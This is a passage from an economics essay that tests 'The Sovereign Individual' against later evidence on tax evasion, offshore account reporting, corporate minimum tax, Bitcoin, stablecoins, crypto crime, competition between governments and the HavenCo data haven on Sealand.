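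About 95 per cent of Danish income was reported by a third party, such as an employer. Evasion was about 0.3 per cent on that income and 40 per cent on the rest, so the overall rate was only around 2 per cent (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.3). After an audit or a threatening letter, people declared more of their self-reported income, but their third-party income hardly changed. This suggests that Danes are honest about their wages mainly because they would be caught if they lied. Even without an audit, the chance of detection for wages is close to 1, since a computer can compare the return with the employer's report.

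The pattern is the same in the United States, where the IRS estimates that people fail to declare about 1 per cent of income when employers report it and withhold tax from it, and about 55 per cent when third parties report little or none of it.

Employers could help their staff evade tax, but they have reasons not to. Wages reduce a company's taxable profit, so it gains by declaring them. A company that kept false accounts would also risk being reported by any bookkeeper or disgruntled employee. Kleven, Claus Thustrup Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez used this second argument in a later paper to explain why countries with large firms can collect much more tax than countries of small farms and shops.

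Davidson and Rees-Mogg overlooked that encryption can stop an outsider from reading a payment but does not stop the company that made it from reporting it to the tax authority. Denmark is an awkward case for their theory, because it collected 45.2 per cent of GDP in tax in 2024, the most in the OECD, and more than half of its revenue comes from personal income tax. Their argument works better for freelancers who sell directly to the public, but these people were already hiding cash income.

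### Online sales and the firms that host them

The online economy did become enormous. The UN's trade and development agency estimated that businesses in 43 countries sold $27 trillion worth of goods and services online in 2022, slightly more than the GDP of the United States. (The comparison flatters the forecast, because sales figures count the same materials again each time one company sells them to another, and GDP does not.)

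For about twenty years, much online trade in the United States escaped sales tax because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1992 that a state could not make a seller collect its sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. Customers were supposed to pay the tax themselves, but very few did. Congress's audit office estimated that states and local governments could have collected $8 billion to $13 billion more in 2017 if they had been able to make all remote sellers collect the tax. The Court overturned its rule in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* in June 2018, and states soon made large marketplaces such as Amazon collect the tax for the small sellers who use them. The European Union gave marketplaces a similar duty for many imported goods in 2021.

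Governments have also made platforms report their users' income, much as employers report wages. Since 2023 EU rules have required companies such as Airbnb, eBay and Uber to tell tax authorities what their sellers, hosts and drivers earn. The United States tightened its rules and then reversed itself. In 2021 Congress lowered the threshold at which payment apps and marketplaces must report a seller's receipts to $600 a year, but the change was so unpopular that the IRS kept delaying it. In July 2025 Congress restored the old threshold of $20,000 and 200 transactions because members did not want their constituents to get tax forms for selling old furniture, and encryption played no part in the decision.

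### Bank accounts abroad

In 1997 it was much easier to hide money offshore than to hide wages. Davidson and Rees-Mogg pointed out that untaxed money grew faster in offshore accounts than taxed money did at home, and people did use such accounts to escape tax. Swiss banks refused to tell foreign tax authorities who their customers were, and economists think people declared hardly any of the wealth they held in tax havens.

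The United States broke this secrecy first. In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping Americans to evade tax, paid $780 million and handed over some customers' names. A 2010 law then threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on certain payments from the United States unless they reported their American customers. Other governments wanted the same information, and in 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard. It works like this:

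1. A bank in, say, Singapore asks each customer where they are resident for tax.
2. Every year the bank reports the balances, interest, dividends and sale proceeds of its foreign customers to Singapore's tax authority.
3. Singapore sends the reports on French residents to France, and those on Danish residents to Denmark.
4. The French and Danish authorities compare the reports with their residents' tax returns.

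Governments began automatically exchanging information on financial accounts in 2017, and more than 100 now take part. In 2023 they exchanged information on over 134 million accounts, which held almost €12 trillion. Governments could get this information by ordering banks to report it, so they did not need the spying that Davidson and Rees-Mogg had dismissed when they wrote that "wedding the IRS with the CIA" would do governments little good.

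The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that offshore tax evasion had fallen by a factor of about three in under ten years. Households still held financial wealth worth about 10 per cent of world GDP offshore, but they evaded tax on only about a quarter of it, down from nearly all. These estimates have a wide margin of error because nobody can observe hidden wealth directly. A Danish study by Hjalte Boas and colleagues (2024) provides firmer evidence because it matched reports from foreign banks with individual tax returns and records of international transfers. After the exchanges of bank information began, Danes brought money home and declared more of the income from what they left abroad. Boas and colleagues estimated that the new system had closed about 70 per cent of the gap in compliance.

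The system still has gaps. The United States has not joined it and sends other governments much less information than it demands from them. Banks mostly rely on what customers tell them about their residence. Dominika Langenmayr and Lennard Zyska (2023) found that deposits in tax havens rose after other countries began to sell citizenship, which suggests that some people buy a passport to mislead their bank.

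The standard also leaves out property. Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry estimated that about a quarter of the money that left tax havens because of the new rules went into real estate. Annette Alstadsæter and colleagues estimated that foreigners owned about $146 billion of property in Dubai in 2020, and found that Norwegian owners had failed to declare about 70 per cent of theirs. In December 2025 the OECD published a framework for exchanging information on property, and more than twenty governments said they would join it by 2029 or 2030.

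Cryptocurrency comes closest to the untaxable money that the forecast described, although investigators can often trace it. Tom Meling, Magne Mogstad and Arnstein Vestre (2024) found that 88 per cent of Norwegians who held cryptocurrency did not declare it, including many who used exchanges that share data with the authorities. But most of those who did not declare it owed little tax.

Governments have responded as they did with banks. Under the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, another OECD standard, exchanges in the EU, Britain and dozens of other places began collecting their customers' tax details in January 2026, and governments will start to swap the data in 2027. People can still hold coins in their own digital wallets and trade them through software that no company runs. In April 2025 the United States repealed a rule that would have made some operators of such software report their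 users' sales. This part of the forecast may hold up for small amounts, and for criminals who never need to convert their coins, but anyone who wants to use coins to buy a house will probably have to go through an exchange or a bank.

### Where the forecast came closer

If governments had to compete by cutting taxes, their tax levels should have converged downwards. The OECD (2018) found that its members' tax levels converged upwards between 1995 and 2016, as the average rose from 33.0 to 34.0 per cent of GDP. Low-tax countries raised taxes faster than the others.

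Governments competed much harder for companies. The average corporate tax rate across more than 140 countries and territories fell from 28 per cent in 2000 to about 21 per cent in 2024. Yet corporate tax revenue in the OECD rose from 2.4 per cent of GDP in 1990 to 3.8 per cent in 2023, partly because governments removed reliefs and partly because profits grew.

Large companies can also leave their staff and customers where they are and move only the profits. A company transfers a patent or a piece of software to a subsidiary in a tax haven, and its businesses elsewhere then pay that subsidiary to use it. The payments reduce profits in the high-tax countries and increase them in the haven. In 2017 Google legally moved €19.9 billion to Bermuda this way through a Dutch shell company. It ended the arrangement after Ireland and the United States changed their tax laws. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier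 and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36 per cent of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015.

An offshore economy did exist, but it depended more on lawyers than on cryptographers, and its main users were companies rather than sovereign individuals. The EU Tax Observatory put the resulting loss at nearly 10 per cent of all corporate tax revenue. Corporate tax supplies about 12 per cent of tax revenue in the average OECD country, so the loss is only a little over 1 per cent of total tax.

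Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected the very rich to gain most, and were partly right. They foresaw online fortunes of more than $10 billion, and many now exist. Akcan Balkir and colleagues (2025) found that the 400 richest Americans paid about 24 per cent of their income in taxes of all kinds between 2018 and 2020, compared with about 30 per cent for the whole population and about 45 per cent for the highest-paid employees. Their wealth is still visible enough for magazines to publish estimates of it every year. They pay a lower rate because their wealth grows inside companies, and governments generally tax shares only when the owner sells them or receives a dividend.

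The threat to leave also has some force. After Norway raised its wealth tax in 2022, Kjell Inge Røkke, one of its richest men, moved to Switzerland, and several others did the same. Norway responded by tightening its tax on people who emigrate with large unrealised gains.

Some countries openly compete for such people. The EU's members had 5 special tax regimes for new residents in 1994 and 28 in 2020. Italy introduced a flat tax of €100,000 a year on all the foreign income of wealthy newcomers in 2017, and has since raised it to €300,000 for new arrivals, which suggests that demand was strong. Since the early 1990s, Denmark has taxed highly paid foreigners at a low flat rate for their first years in the country. Kleven, Camille Landais, Saez and Esben Schultz (2014) found that the scheme doubled the number of foreigners earning just above the qualifying salary, relative to those just below.

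Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected such bargaining to become general, but governments offer these terms to a small group and charge everyone else the normal rate. Peter Egger, Sergey Nigai and Nora Strecker (2019) found signs of the same split in income tax more broadly, with globalisation after the mid-1990s reducing the tax burden on the best-paid 1 per cent of workers in rich countries and increasing it on the middle class. Mobility therefore seems to have had a larger effect on who pays tax than on how much governments collect.

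### The minimum tax on large companies

Governments have also tried to limit competition over corporate tax. In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent in every country where they operate. Suppose a French group of that size reports a profit of €100 million in a haven that has no corporate tax and where the group has no staff. France can then charge a top-up tax of €15 million. If France does not, other countries where the group does business can collect the money. The haven therefore gains little by keeping its rate at zero, because other countries collect the tax it gives up. Bermuda, which had never taxed company profits, introduced a 15 per cent tax on large groups in 2025.

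The rules allow countries to compete for real investment. A company can exclude part of its profit, in proportion to its payroll, buildings and machinery in a country, and governments can still return money to companies through certain tax credits.

The EU, Britain, Japan and dozens of other governments have put the global minimum tax into law, but the United States never adopted it. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement behind it had no force in the United States. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies, but dropped it that June after the other G7 governments promised an exemption. The wider group of countries agreed to the exemption in January 2026. Multinationals with American parent companies no longer face top-up taxes from foreign governments on profits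 they earn in the United States or in third countries. They remain subject to an American minimum tax on foreign profits, which applies a lower rate to the worldwide total rather than to each country, so a company can offset low taxes in one place against high taxes in another. They still owe any minimum tax that a country charges on profits earned within its own borders, including Bermuda's.

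## Cryptocurrency and state money

A government can also raise revenue by having its central bank create money, which costs almost nothing. Economists call the gain seigniorage. It comes at the expense of people who hold the currency, who lose purchasing power when prices rise. Davidson and Rees-Mogg treated inflation as a yearly tax on wealth. By their figures, the dollar lost 84 per cent of its value between 1949 and mid-1995, and even the German mark, the steadiest currency, lost 71 per cent. They expected private digital money to end this tax. Hayek had proposed private money twenty years earlier, and after 2009 many people expected Bitcoin to replace central banks.

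### Private money before Bitcoin

In *Denationalisation of Money* (1976), the economist Friedrich Hayek proposed letting banks issue their own currencies. If a bank issued too much, its currency would lose value and its customers would leave, so Hayek expected banks to limit the quantity and keep the value steady. He thought competing currencies would also make it hard for governments to stop people and capital from crossing borders. According to *Our only hope for a stable money is … to protect money*, a 2024 history of the campaign, he asked a young supporter to present a gold coin, the "Hayek Half", to show the idea in physical form.

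Hayek's scheme depended on governments giving up their monopoly on money, and none has done so. In 1978 he called the scheme more practicable than a common European currency, which he thought utopian, according to the ECB speech *Hayek* (1999). The euro was introduced in 1999, and 21 countries now use it.

David Chaum, whose idea the cypherpunks' remailers used, was worried about surveillance rather than inflation. Chaum (1985), in *Security without Identification Card Computers to make Big Brother Obsolete*, warned that computerised payments would let organisations compile a file on everyone's habits. His remedy was the blind signature, which he compared to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The bank's mark passes through to a slip that the bank cannot see. With the small RSA key from the earlier example (public numbers 33 and 3, private number 7), which now belongs to a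 bank, it works like this:

1. Alice picks a note number, 5, and a secret blinding number, 2. She raises 2 to the power 3, multiplies by 5 to get 40, divides by 33 and sends the bank the remainder, 7.
2. The bank takes a dollar from her account and signs the 7. It raises 7 to its private power, 7, and returns the remainder, 28.
3. Alice divides 28 by her blinding number and gets 14, which is the bank's signature on the number 5.
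4. A shop raises 14 to the power 3, gets the remainder 5, and knows that the note is good.

The bank saw only the number 7 when Alice withdrew the dollar. When the shop deposits it, the bank sees the note number, 5, and its own signature, 14. Any other note number would also have given 7 with some other blinding number, so the bank cannot link the deposit to the withdrawal, however much computing power it has. The bank keeps a list of the notes it has paid, so Alice cannot spend one twice.

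Chaum's cash would have reduced the information available to governments but not their control over money itself, because an ordinary bank issued it in dollars. The payer could also reveal a note's number later, letting the bank see who had deposited it. Chaum expected this to discourage bribery and extortion.

His company, DigiCash, filed for bankruptcy in 1998, when Nicholas Negroponte was its chairman. American Banker, a trade newspaper, reported that the only American bank to offer the product had signed up 5,000 customers in three years. Together they held well under $100,000, an average of less than $20 each. Shoppers already trusted credit cards online, and few wanted to pay for anonymity. The firm's buyers kept the software and dropped the anonymous coins, according to American Banker's *The Tech Scene*.

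Davidson and Rees-Mogg had published their forecast the year before. Their "cybermoney" would probably consist of encrypted receipts for gold, issued by a mining company or a Swiss bank for a fee of about 1 per cent a year. Paper money would remain for "the poor and computer-illiterate". They saw a precedent in Scotland, where private banks issued competing notes until 1844. They concluded that nobody could inflate the money, because nobody can forge a receipt built on very large prime numbers.

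A digital signature on a gold receipt proves that the bank issued it, but not that the gold is in the vault. A dishonest bank could sign receipts for twice as much gold as it holds, and every signature would be valid. Customers would still need auditors, and courts to punish the bank.

In 1996 a Florida doctor, Douglas Jackson, started e-gold, a company that let customers transfer claims on stored gold. At its height they moved about $2 billion a year. Criminals liked it because it barely checked identities. American prosecutors charged Jackson in 2007, and he pleaded guilty the next year to running an unlicensed money transmitter and conspiring to launder money. Because the company had an address and a vault, the government could act against it as easily as against a bank.

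American prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so the forecast that inflation would end was wrong. The price of gold did rise, as Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected, from about $330 an ounce to more than $4,000 in October 2025, with central banks among the biggest buyers.

### How Bitcoin does without an issuer

Satoshi Nakamoto's design for Bitcoin had no company that prosecutors could charge. Nakamoto (2008) listed "No mint or other trusted parties" among its main properties in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*. The following February, Nakamoto (2009) complained in *Bitcoin open source implementation of P2P currency* that central banks had to be trusted not to debase money, and that "the history of fiat currencies is full of breaches of that trust".

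Chaum's bank prevented double spending by keeping a list. Bitcoin gives the list to everyone:

- **The ledger.** Thousands of computers each hold a copy of every payment ever made. Coins belong to addresses, which are derived from public keys, and the owner spends them by signing with the matching private key.
- **Mining.** About every ten minutes, one computer adds a block of new payments. To win the right to do so, miners race to find a number that makes a scrambled summary of the block start with enough zeros. Finding it takes an enormous number of guesses, and checking it takes one.
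- **The chain.** Each block contains a summary of the one before. Anyone who wants to alter an old payment has to redo the work on every later block, faster than all the other miners together. A miner with a tenth of the computing power has about one chance in 4,000 of reversing a payment that is six blocks deep.
- **The supply.** The winner of each race receives new coins, at first 50 per block. The reward halves every 210,000 blocks, or roughly every four years, so the total can never exceed 210,000 × 50 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 21 million. Just over 20 million exist.

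A miner with more than half the computing power could reverse recent payments. The economist Kevin Dowd argued that mining tends to concentrate in a few hands and that this undermines Bitcoin's long-term prospects. He was right about the tendency, since by 2025 the two largest mining pools were finding nearly half the blocks. Nobody has yet used such a position to rewrite the ledger, probably because that would destroy the value of the coins miners earn.

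In *Hyperbitcoinization* (2014), Daniel Krawisz predicted the end of central banks, which Nakamoto had not done. He argued that Bitcoin would drive out national currencies one by one because people would voluntarily switch to a better money, and that capital controls would not keep it out. He expected each collapse to be faster than a hyperinflation and much less damaging, but gave no date. More than five years later, a review published by BullionStar, a gold dealer, found little evidence of a takeover, and no national currency has collapsed in this way since.

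### A public record of every payment

Nakamoto's announcement said that users could be anonymous, but Bitcoin's ledger is public and permanent. Suppose Alice has 0.3 of a bitcoin at one address and 0.5 at another, and wants to pay 0.7. Her software has to spend from both in one transaction, so anyone looking at the ledger can infer that one person owns the two addresses. The design paper acknowledges that this kind of linking is unavoidable, in a passage reprinted in HackerNoon's *Bitcoin White Paper*. If Alice bought the first coins at an exchange that has a copy of her passport, an investigator who obtains that record can identify her as the owner of the second address too, and can link her to many of her other transactions.

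Firms such as Chainalysis trace bitcoin payments on a large scale. A detective can follow a bitcoin payment from ten years ago more easily than cash spent last week, although Peter Thiel, in a line that Weyl quotes, has called crypto libertarian.

Governments could control cryptocurrency through the exchanges because few shops, landlords or tax offices take bitcoin, so owners eventually need ordinary money. In 2013 the US Treasury told exchanges to follow the same rules as other money transmitters, including checking customers' identities. Binance, the world's largest exchange, had no official headquarters, but it had American customers and its founder did not want to become a fugitive. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to breaking American anti-money-laundering law and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

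Monero, a rival coin, hides the sender and the amount, so it is much harder to trace. Governments have therefore pressed exchanges to drop it. Binance stopped trading it in 2024, and EU rules will ban exchanges from handling such coins from July 2027. People can still use Monero, but it is harder to convert into euros.

### Payments, savings and price swings

Bitcoin's ledger handles roughly half a million transactions a day, while Visa handles about 700 million. A Federal Reserve survey found that 7 per cent of American adults bought or held cryptocurrency as an investment in 2024, and about 2 per cent used it to pay for something or send money.

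Bitcoin's fixed supply helps to explain why so few people spend it. If D is the dollar value of all the bitcoin that people want to hold, and M is the number of coins, the price is D/M. A central bank can issue more money when demand rises and withdraw it when demand falls, but Bitcoin's M follows a timetable, so the price moves with D. It fell from nearly $69,000 in November 2021 to under $16,000 a year later. It passed $126,000 in October 2025 and was below $81,000 within seven weeks. Few people would want a mortgage in a currency this volatile. On this point Bitcoin is the opposite of Hayek's plan, in which issuers would vary the quantity of their currency to keep its value steady.

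Bitcoin has done better as an investment than as money. At its 2025 peak, all existing bitcoin was worth about $2.5 trillion, roughly a ninth of the American money supply as measured by M2. Many owners hold it through intermediaries, including investment funds that American regulators approved in January 2024. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, runs the biggest of these funds.

Weyl pointed out that modern cryptocurrency is nearly the opposite of the money in *The Sovereign Individual*, which was literally gold, whereas a bitcoin is not a claim on anything. This is a fair criticism of people who credit the book with predicting Bitcoin. He was less fair when he treated as absurd the book's remark that one party to every transaction would be using a foreign currency. Davidson and Rees-Mogg were writing about transactions that span the globe, where the remark is close to self-evident.

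### China and El Salvador

China restricted cryptocurrency more harshly than any other large country. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that the country had three-quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining power in September 2019 and a little under half by the spring of 2021, when officials began closing the mines. On 24 September 2021 the central bank and nine other agencies declared all cryptocurrency trading illegal.

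After the ban, the network's computing power roughly halved within weeks, but payments continued, and miners elsewhere had made up the loss by the end of the year. Some miners in China kept operating in secret, and the Cambridge group estimated the country's share of computing power at about a fifth in January 2022. Trading also continued. Chainalysis estimated that people in China received $86 billion worth of cryptocurrency in the year to June 2023, mostly through informal dealers. China could not shut Bitcoin down, but it kept Bitcoin out of shops, banks and payment apps, where it might have reduced use of the yuan. China also created its own digital currency, on which banks began paying interest in January 2026.

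El Salvador tried the opposite policy. On the initiative of President Nayib Bukele, it made Bitcoin legal tender on 7 September 2021 and required businesses to accept it. The government offered $30 in bitcoin to anyone who downloaded its payment app. Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten (2023) surveyed 1,800 households and found that most people who downloaded the app did so for the $30. More than 60 per cent of those who downloaded it made no payments after spending the $30. About a fifth of firms accepted bitcoin, and most of those that made sales in it converted the money into dollars.

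In December 2024 El Salvador's government agreed to a $1.4 billion loan from the International Monetary Fund, which wanted limits on the country's bitcoin policy. In January 2025 the legislature changed the law so that businesses could refuse bitcoin and citizens could no longer pay taxes in it. President Bukele's office kept announcing purchases, but in July the IMF said the reported increases came from moving coins between government wallets.

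El Salvador is weaker evidence about state money than it looks, because it had given up its own currency for the US dollar in 2001 and had no monetary power left to lose. The president had to make Bitcoin compulsory, which Krawisz's theory of voluntary switching would not predict, and even then most people kept using dollars.

### Governments as owners of bitcoin

Police have seized a lot of cryptocurrency, usually by finding the keys.

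| Who seized it | Source of the coins | Bitcoins | Value at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2013 | Silk Road and its founder | About 174,000 | About $30 million |
| London police, 2018 | Zhimin Qian, who defrauded Chinese investors | 61,000 | About £300 million |
| Chinese police, by 2020 | PlusToken, a pyramid scheme | About 195,000 | About $4 billion in late 2020 |
| US agents, 2022 | Hackers of the Bitfinex exchange | About 94,000 | $3.6 billion |
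| Saxony's police, 2024 | A film piracy site | About 50,000 | About €2 billion |
| US prosecutors, 2025 | Chen Zhi, accused of running scam compounds in Cambodia | 127,271 | About $15 billion |

These six cases total about 700,000 coins, or 3.5 per cent of all bitcoin in existence. In the Bitfinex case, agents decrypted a file of keys that one of the thieves had stored online. American prosecutors have not explained how they obtained Chen's coins. Outside researchers found that the keys to those coins came from a faulty random-number generator with only about four billion possible outputs, which a computer can search in hours.

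Bitcoin owners can stop the police from seizing their coins by keeping the key secret. In 2021 prosecutors in the Bavarian town of Kempten held a fraudster's wallet containing more than 1,700 bitcoins but could not open it, because he refused to give them the password even after serving his sentence. A government can freeze a bank account with a letter, so Bitcoin has taken away a real state power over people who keep quiet and can wait.

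Bitcoin, which was supposed to displace the Treasury, has become one of its assets. The American government used to auction the bitcoin it seized, but in March 2025 President Trump ordered it to keep forfeited coins in a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve. The order allows further purchases only if they cost taxpayers nothing. David Sacks, the White House adviser on the subject, complained that earlier governments had received $366 million for about 195,000 coins that would by then have been worth more than $17 billion.

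### Dollars issued by private companies

None of these forecasters expected the most widely used digital money to be the dollar. A stablecoin is a token that moves on a shared ledger much as a bitcoin does, but its issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed price, usually one US dollar. The issuer puts customers' dollars mostly into short-term US government debt and keeps the interest. The total value of stablecoins passed $300 billion in October 2025, nearly all of it pegged to the dollar. Tether, the largest issuer, reported in September 2025 that it had $135 billion in US Treasury securities, directly and indirectly, which was more than South Korea held.

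People have tried to build stable coins without dollar reserves. TerraUSD relied on a sister token, Luna, which the system created or destroyed to hold TerraUSD's price at a dollar. When holders rushed to sell in May 2022, the system created so much Luna that the token became worthless, and investors lost about $40 billion. Even a well-run coin backed by dollars can fall below a dollar. USDC, the second largest, fell to about 88 cents in March 2023 because $3.3 billion of its reserves were in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. It recovered when the American government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

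Stablecoins are used mostly for trading. McKinsey and the data firm Artemis estimated that only about $390 billion of the $35 trillion transferred in 2025 was for real payments, such as wages, remittances and invoices. That is about 1 per cent of the value transferred and 0.02 per cent of the world's payments.

Congress gave stablecoins a legal framework in July 2025 with the GENIUS Act, which takes effect by 18 January 2027. Issuers must hold a dollar of cash, Treasury bills or similar assets for every token, publish their reserves each month, and be able to freeze tokens when a court or agency lawfully orders it. They may not pay interest to holders. Tether, now based in El Salvador, launched a separate token for the American market in January 2026 through a federally chartered bank, and in February the main federal bank regulator proposed detailed rules. The House passed a broader bill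 on crypto markets in July 2025, but a Senate committee postponed its vote in January 2026 after Coinbase, the largest American exchange, objected to limits on the rewards that exchanges pay to people who hold stablecoins.

American officials support stablecoins largely because issuers lend to the government by buying Treasury bills. In a 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Rashad Ahmed and Iñaki Aldasoro found that an inflow of $3.5 billion into stablecoins lowers the yield on three-month Treasury bills by about 0.02 percentage points within ten days. The effect is tiny, though it would matter more if the sector grew tenfold.

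Tether's power to freeze its tokens in anyone's wallet is probably more important. The US government has no such power over a $100 bill in a drawer in Buenos Aires. By late 2025 Tether had frozen about $3 billion worth of tokens, often at the request of police. In exchange for a stable price, stablecoin users therefore rely on the kind of trusted middleman that Nakamoto wanted to remove.

### Thieves, extortionists and sanctioned states

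Cryptocurrency has weakened governments most in the fight against cross-border crime. It has helped the ransomware gangs described earlier, as well as thieves who could never have moved such large sums through banks. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Chainalysis estimated that North Korea stole about $2 billion that year, several times what it earns from its recorded exports to China. The hackers quickly swap stolen stablecoins for coins that no company can freeze.

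Investigators can sometimes recover money by tracing it. Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, paid 75 bitcoins to extortionists in May 2021, and the Justice Department recovered about 64 of them a month later. To make coins harder to trace, thieves use mixers, which pool many people's coins and send them to new addresses. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on one mixer, Tornado Cash, in 2022. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury could not do this, because part of Tornado Cash was software that nobody owned or could change. A jury still convicted one of its developers, Roman Storm, in 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitter.

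Sanctioned governments have become large users of cryptocurrency. Chainalysis counted $154 billion going to illicit addresses in 2025, more than twice the year before, and most of the increase came from sanctioned parties. The main cause was A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the Russian rouble, which handled $93 billion in its first year, though this is turnover and can count the same money many times. A sanctioned Russian state bank holds the coin's reserves. The analysis firm Elliptic found that Iran's central bank had bought at least $507 million of Tether's dollar tokens. So cryptocurrency weakens one state power, the American ability to cut enemies off from banks, but the main people to gain are officials of other states rather than sovereign individuals.

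### People with weak currencies

Ordinary people gain most from cryptocurrency where the national currency is unreliable. Argentina's prices more than tripled in 2023, and stablecoins made up over 60 per cent of the country's crypto transactions in Chainalysis's figures for the following year. In Bolivia, where dollars were scarce, some shops were pricing imported goods in Tether's token by 2025. Clemens Graf von Luckner, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff studied 45 million trades on a peer-to-peer exchange. In at least 7 per cent of them, people held bitcoin only briefly between one payment in ordinary currency and another, and about a fifth of those trades moved money across a border. That is a modest leak in capital controls, but the method catches only the most obvious cases.

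Governments lose some of their inflation tax when people move their money into stablecoins. The tax is roughly the inflation rate multiplied by the value of the money people hold. If Argentines hold pesos worth 10 per cent of national income and inflation is 50 per cent, the government gains about 5 per cent of national income. If they move half those pesos into stablecoins, it gains 2.5 per cent, and would need 100 per cent inflation to gain 5 per cent again. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected governments in places with few computers to inflate freely at the expense of the poor, who would have no alternative, but cheap phones have since given many of those people one.

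Argentines had been moving their savings out of pesos for decades before Bitcoin existed. According to official statistics, they keep well over 200 billion US dollars outside the country's banking system, much of it in cash. That is of the same order as the world's entire stock of stablecoins. Tokens make this easier, especially for people without a safe or a foreign bank account.

Nigeria shows how a weaker state responds. In 2021 its central bank told banks to close accounts that dealt in cryptocurrency. Trading moved to informal channels, and the central bank reversed the policy in December 2023. Two months later, with the naira falling fast, the government blocked Binance's website and detained two of its executives who had come to Abuja for talks. One escaped, and the other, Tigran Gambaryan, a former US tax investigator known for tracing bitcoin, spent about eight months in custody.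 Binance stopped handling the naira, but Nigerians kept buying dollar-pegged tokens from one another.

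## Data havens, sea platforms and private cities

Cryptocurrency can move savings out of a government's reach, but their owner still lives on some government's territory. Since the 1990s, several groups have tried to move people and computers out of reach as well. Some tried to settle outside the territory of every state, while others asked a state to let them run a piece of its land under different rules.

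### Choosing a government as a customer chooses a firm

One source of the idea is a 1956 paper about American towns by the economist Charles Tiebout. Governments find it hard to learn what public services people want, because each person gains by understating what they would pay and letting others cover the cost. Tiebout argued that people show what they want when they choose where to live. A family that cares about schools moves to a town with high taxes and good schools, and a retired couple moves somewhere cheaper. Towns then compete for residents much as shops compete for customers.

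Tiebout's model explicitly assumes that everyone can move freely, knows what each town offers and has many towns to choose from. It also assumes that no town's services affect its neighbours, and that people live on dividends, so jobs don't tie them to a place.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman, an economist who had fled Nazi Germany, argued that dissatisfied customers or citizens can either leave or complain, and that leaving can do harm because the first to go are often those who would have complained most effectively. Nigeria's railways stayed bad after lorries began to compete with them, because the customers who cared most about service switched to lorries and the railway could count on public money to replace their fares. Hirschman later found that leaving and complaining can also reinforce each other. In 1989 the East Germans who fled through Hungary encouraged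 those who stayed to march in Leipzig, and the government soon fell.

Later writers kept the idea of exit and mostly dropped Hirschman's worry about it. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected governments to end up treating people as customers. Patri Friedman, a software engineer and grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, made the argument more carefully with Brad Taylor in a 2012 article. They described government as an industry with too little competition, because it is nearly impossible to found a new one and expensive to switch between the old ones. Suppose two governments provide equally good services and charge a household t₁ and t₂ a year. If moving costs m, and the household plans ahead for Y years, it gains by moving only when

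(t₁ − t₂) · Y > m

If moving to another country costs a household $60,000 and the household plans ten years ahead, its government can charge it $6,000 a year more than a rival government would before the household leaves. If the household could tow its house to another country for $5,000, its government could overcharge it by only $500 a year. Friedman wanted to build on water to make moving cheaper.

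The argument has two gaps. Much of the difficulty of moving (m) comes from leaving behind jobs, relatives and a familiar language, and a floating house does not reduce that difficulty. Tiebout's towns are also all in the United States, whose government stops them from robbing their residents or invading one another. People who leave every state have to find that protection elsewhere.

### HavenCo on Sealand

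During the Second World War, Britain built an anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea, seven miles off its coast. Roy Bates, a pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. In 1968 a British court acquitted him on firearms charges because the platform stood outside British waters, which then extended three miles from shore. No government has formally recognised Sealand.

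Grimmelmann (2012), in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, describes how a group of American entrepreneurs tried to run a data haven on Sealand. Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, who shared the cypherpunks' faith in cryptography, wanted a place with fast computers and permissive laws where people could store what other countries forbade. They had given up on the Caribbean island of Anguilla, where gambling and pornography were illegal and a court could close a company. In 2000 they founded HavenCo, which would rent out computers on Sealand to customers such as online casinos and companies that wanted records no court could demand. It banned spam, child pornography and the laundering of drug money.

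HavenCo's founders hoped for revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year. Lackey told *Wired* that within ten years HavenCo would probably have computers on ships, satellites and the moon. But it had about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. It had said it would fill the machine rooms in the south tower with nitrogen to keep intruders out. Visitors could not see these rooms because they were empty. The company that supplied its cable link to England went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, and the satellite link that replaced it was about as fast as a good home connection.

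HavenCo also fell out with its landlords, the Bates family. In 2002 an entrepreneur proposed streaming films from Sealand, with only one customer at a time watching each legally bought DVD. The family refused, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against them. Lackey complained that HavenCo faced more restrictions than an American internet provider. That November the family agreed to take over the company and restructure its debts. By Lackey's account, they broke the agreement within days, kept his personal computers and still owed him $220,000. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes this and says he too put a great deal into HavenCo for almost no return.

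To sue, Lackey would have had to persuade a court in another country that it had authority over Sealand. Winning would have destroyed the company's selling point, because a court that could make Sealand pay its debts could also make it hand over customers' data.

The law professors Goldsmith and Wu, who argued that governments control the internet through intermediaries, attributed HavenCo's failure to governments' power over firms such as banks. Grimmelmann considers this incomplete and concludes that HavenCo had too little law. It rejected the laws of every nation, but it needed international law to protect Sealand from Britain, and Sealand's law to protect HavenCo from the Bates family. Sealand had fewer than ten residents and a constitution that gave its monarch the final say on everything. HavenCo's business plan had named a breach of contract by the family as the only risk from Sealand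 and judged it unlikely.

HavenCo, whose website went offline in 2008, was also badly run and unlucky in its timing, so its failure does not prove that every data haven must fail. But Grimmelmann's point about protection would apply to a well-run data haven too. Sealand's own head of security said in 2001 that Britain would never let a foreign power seize the platform. When it caught fire in 2006, a British rescue helicopter and a firefighting tug came to help.

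### Settlements at sea

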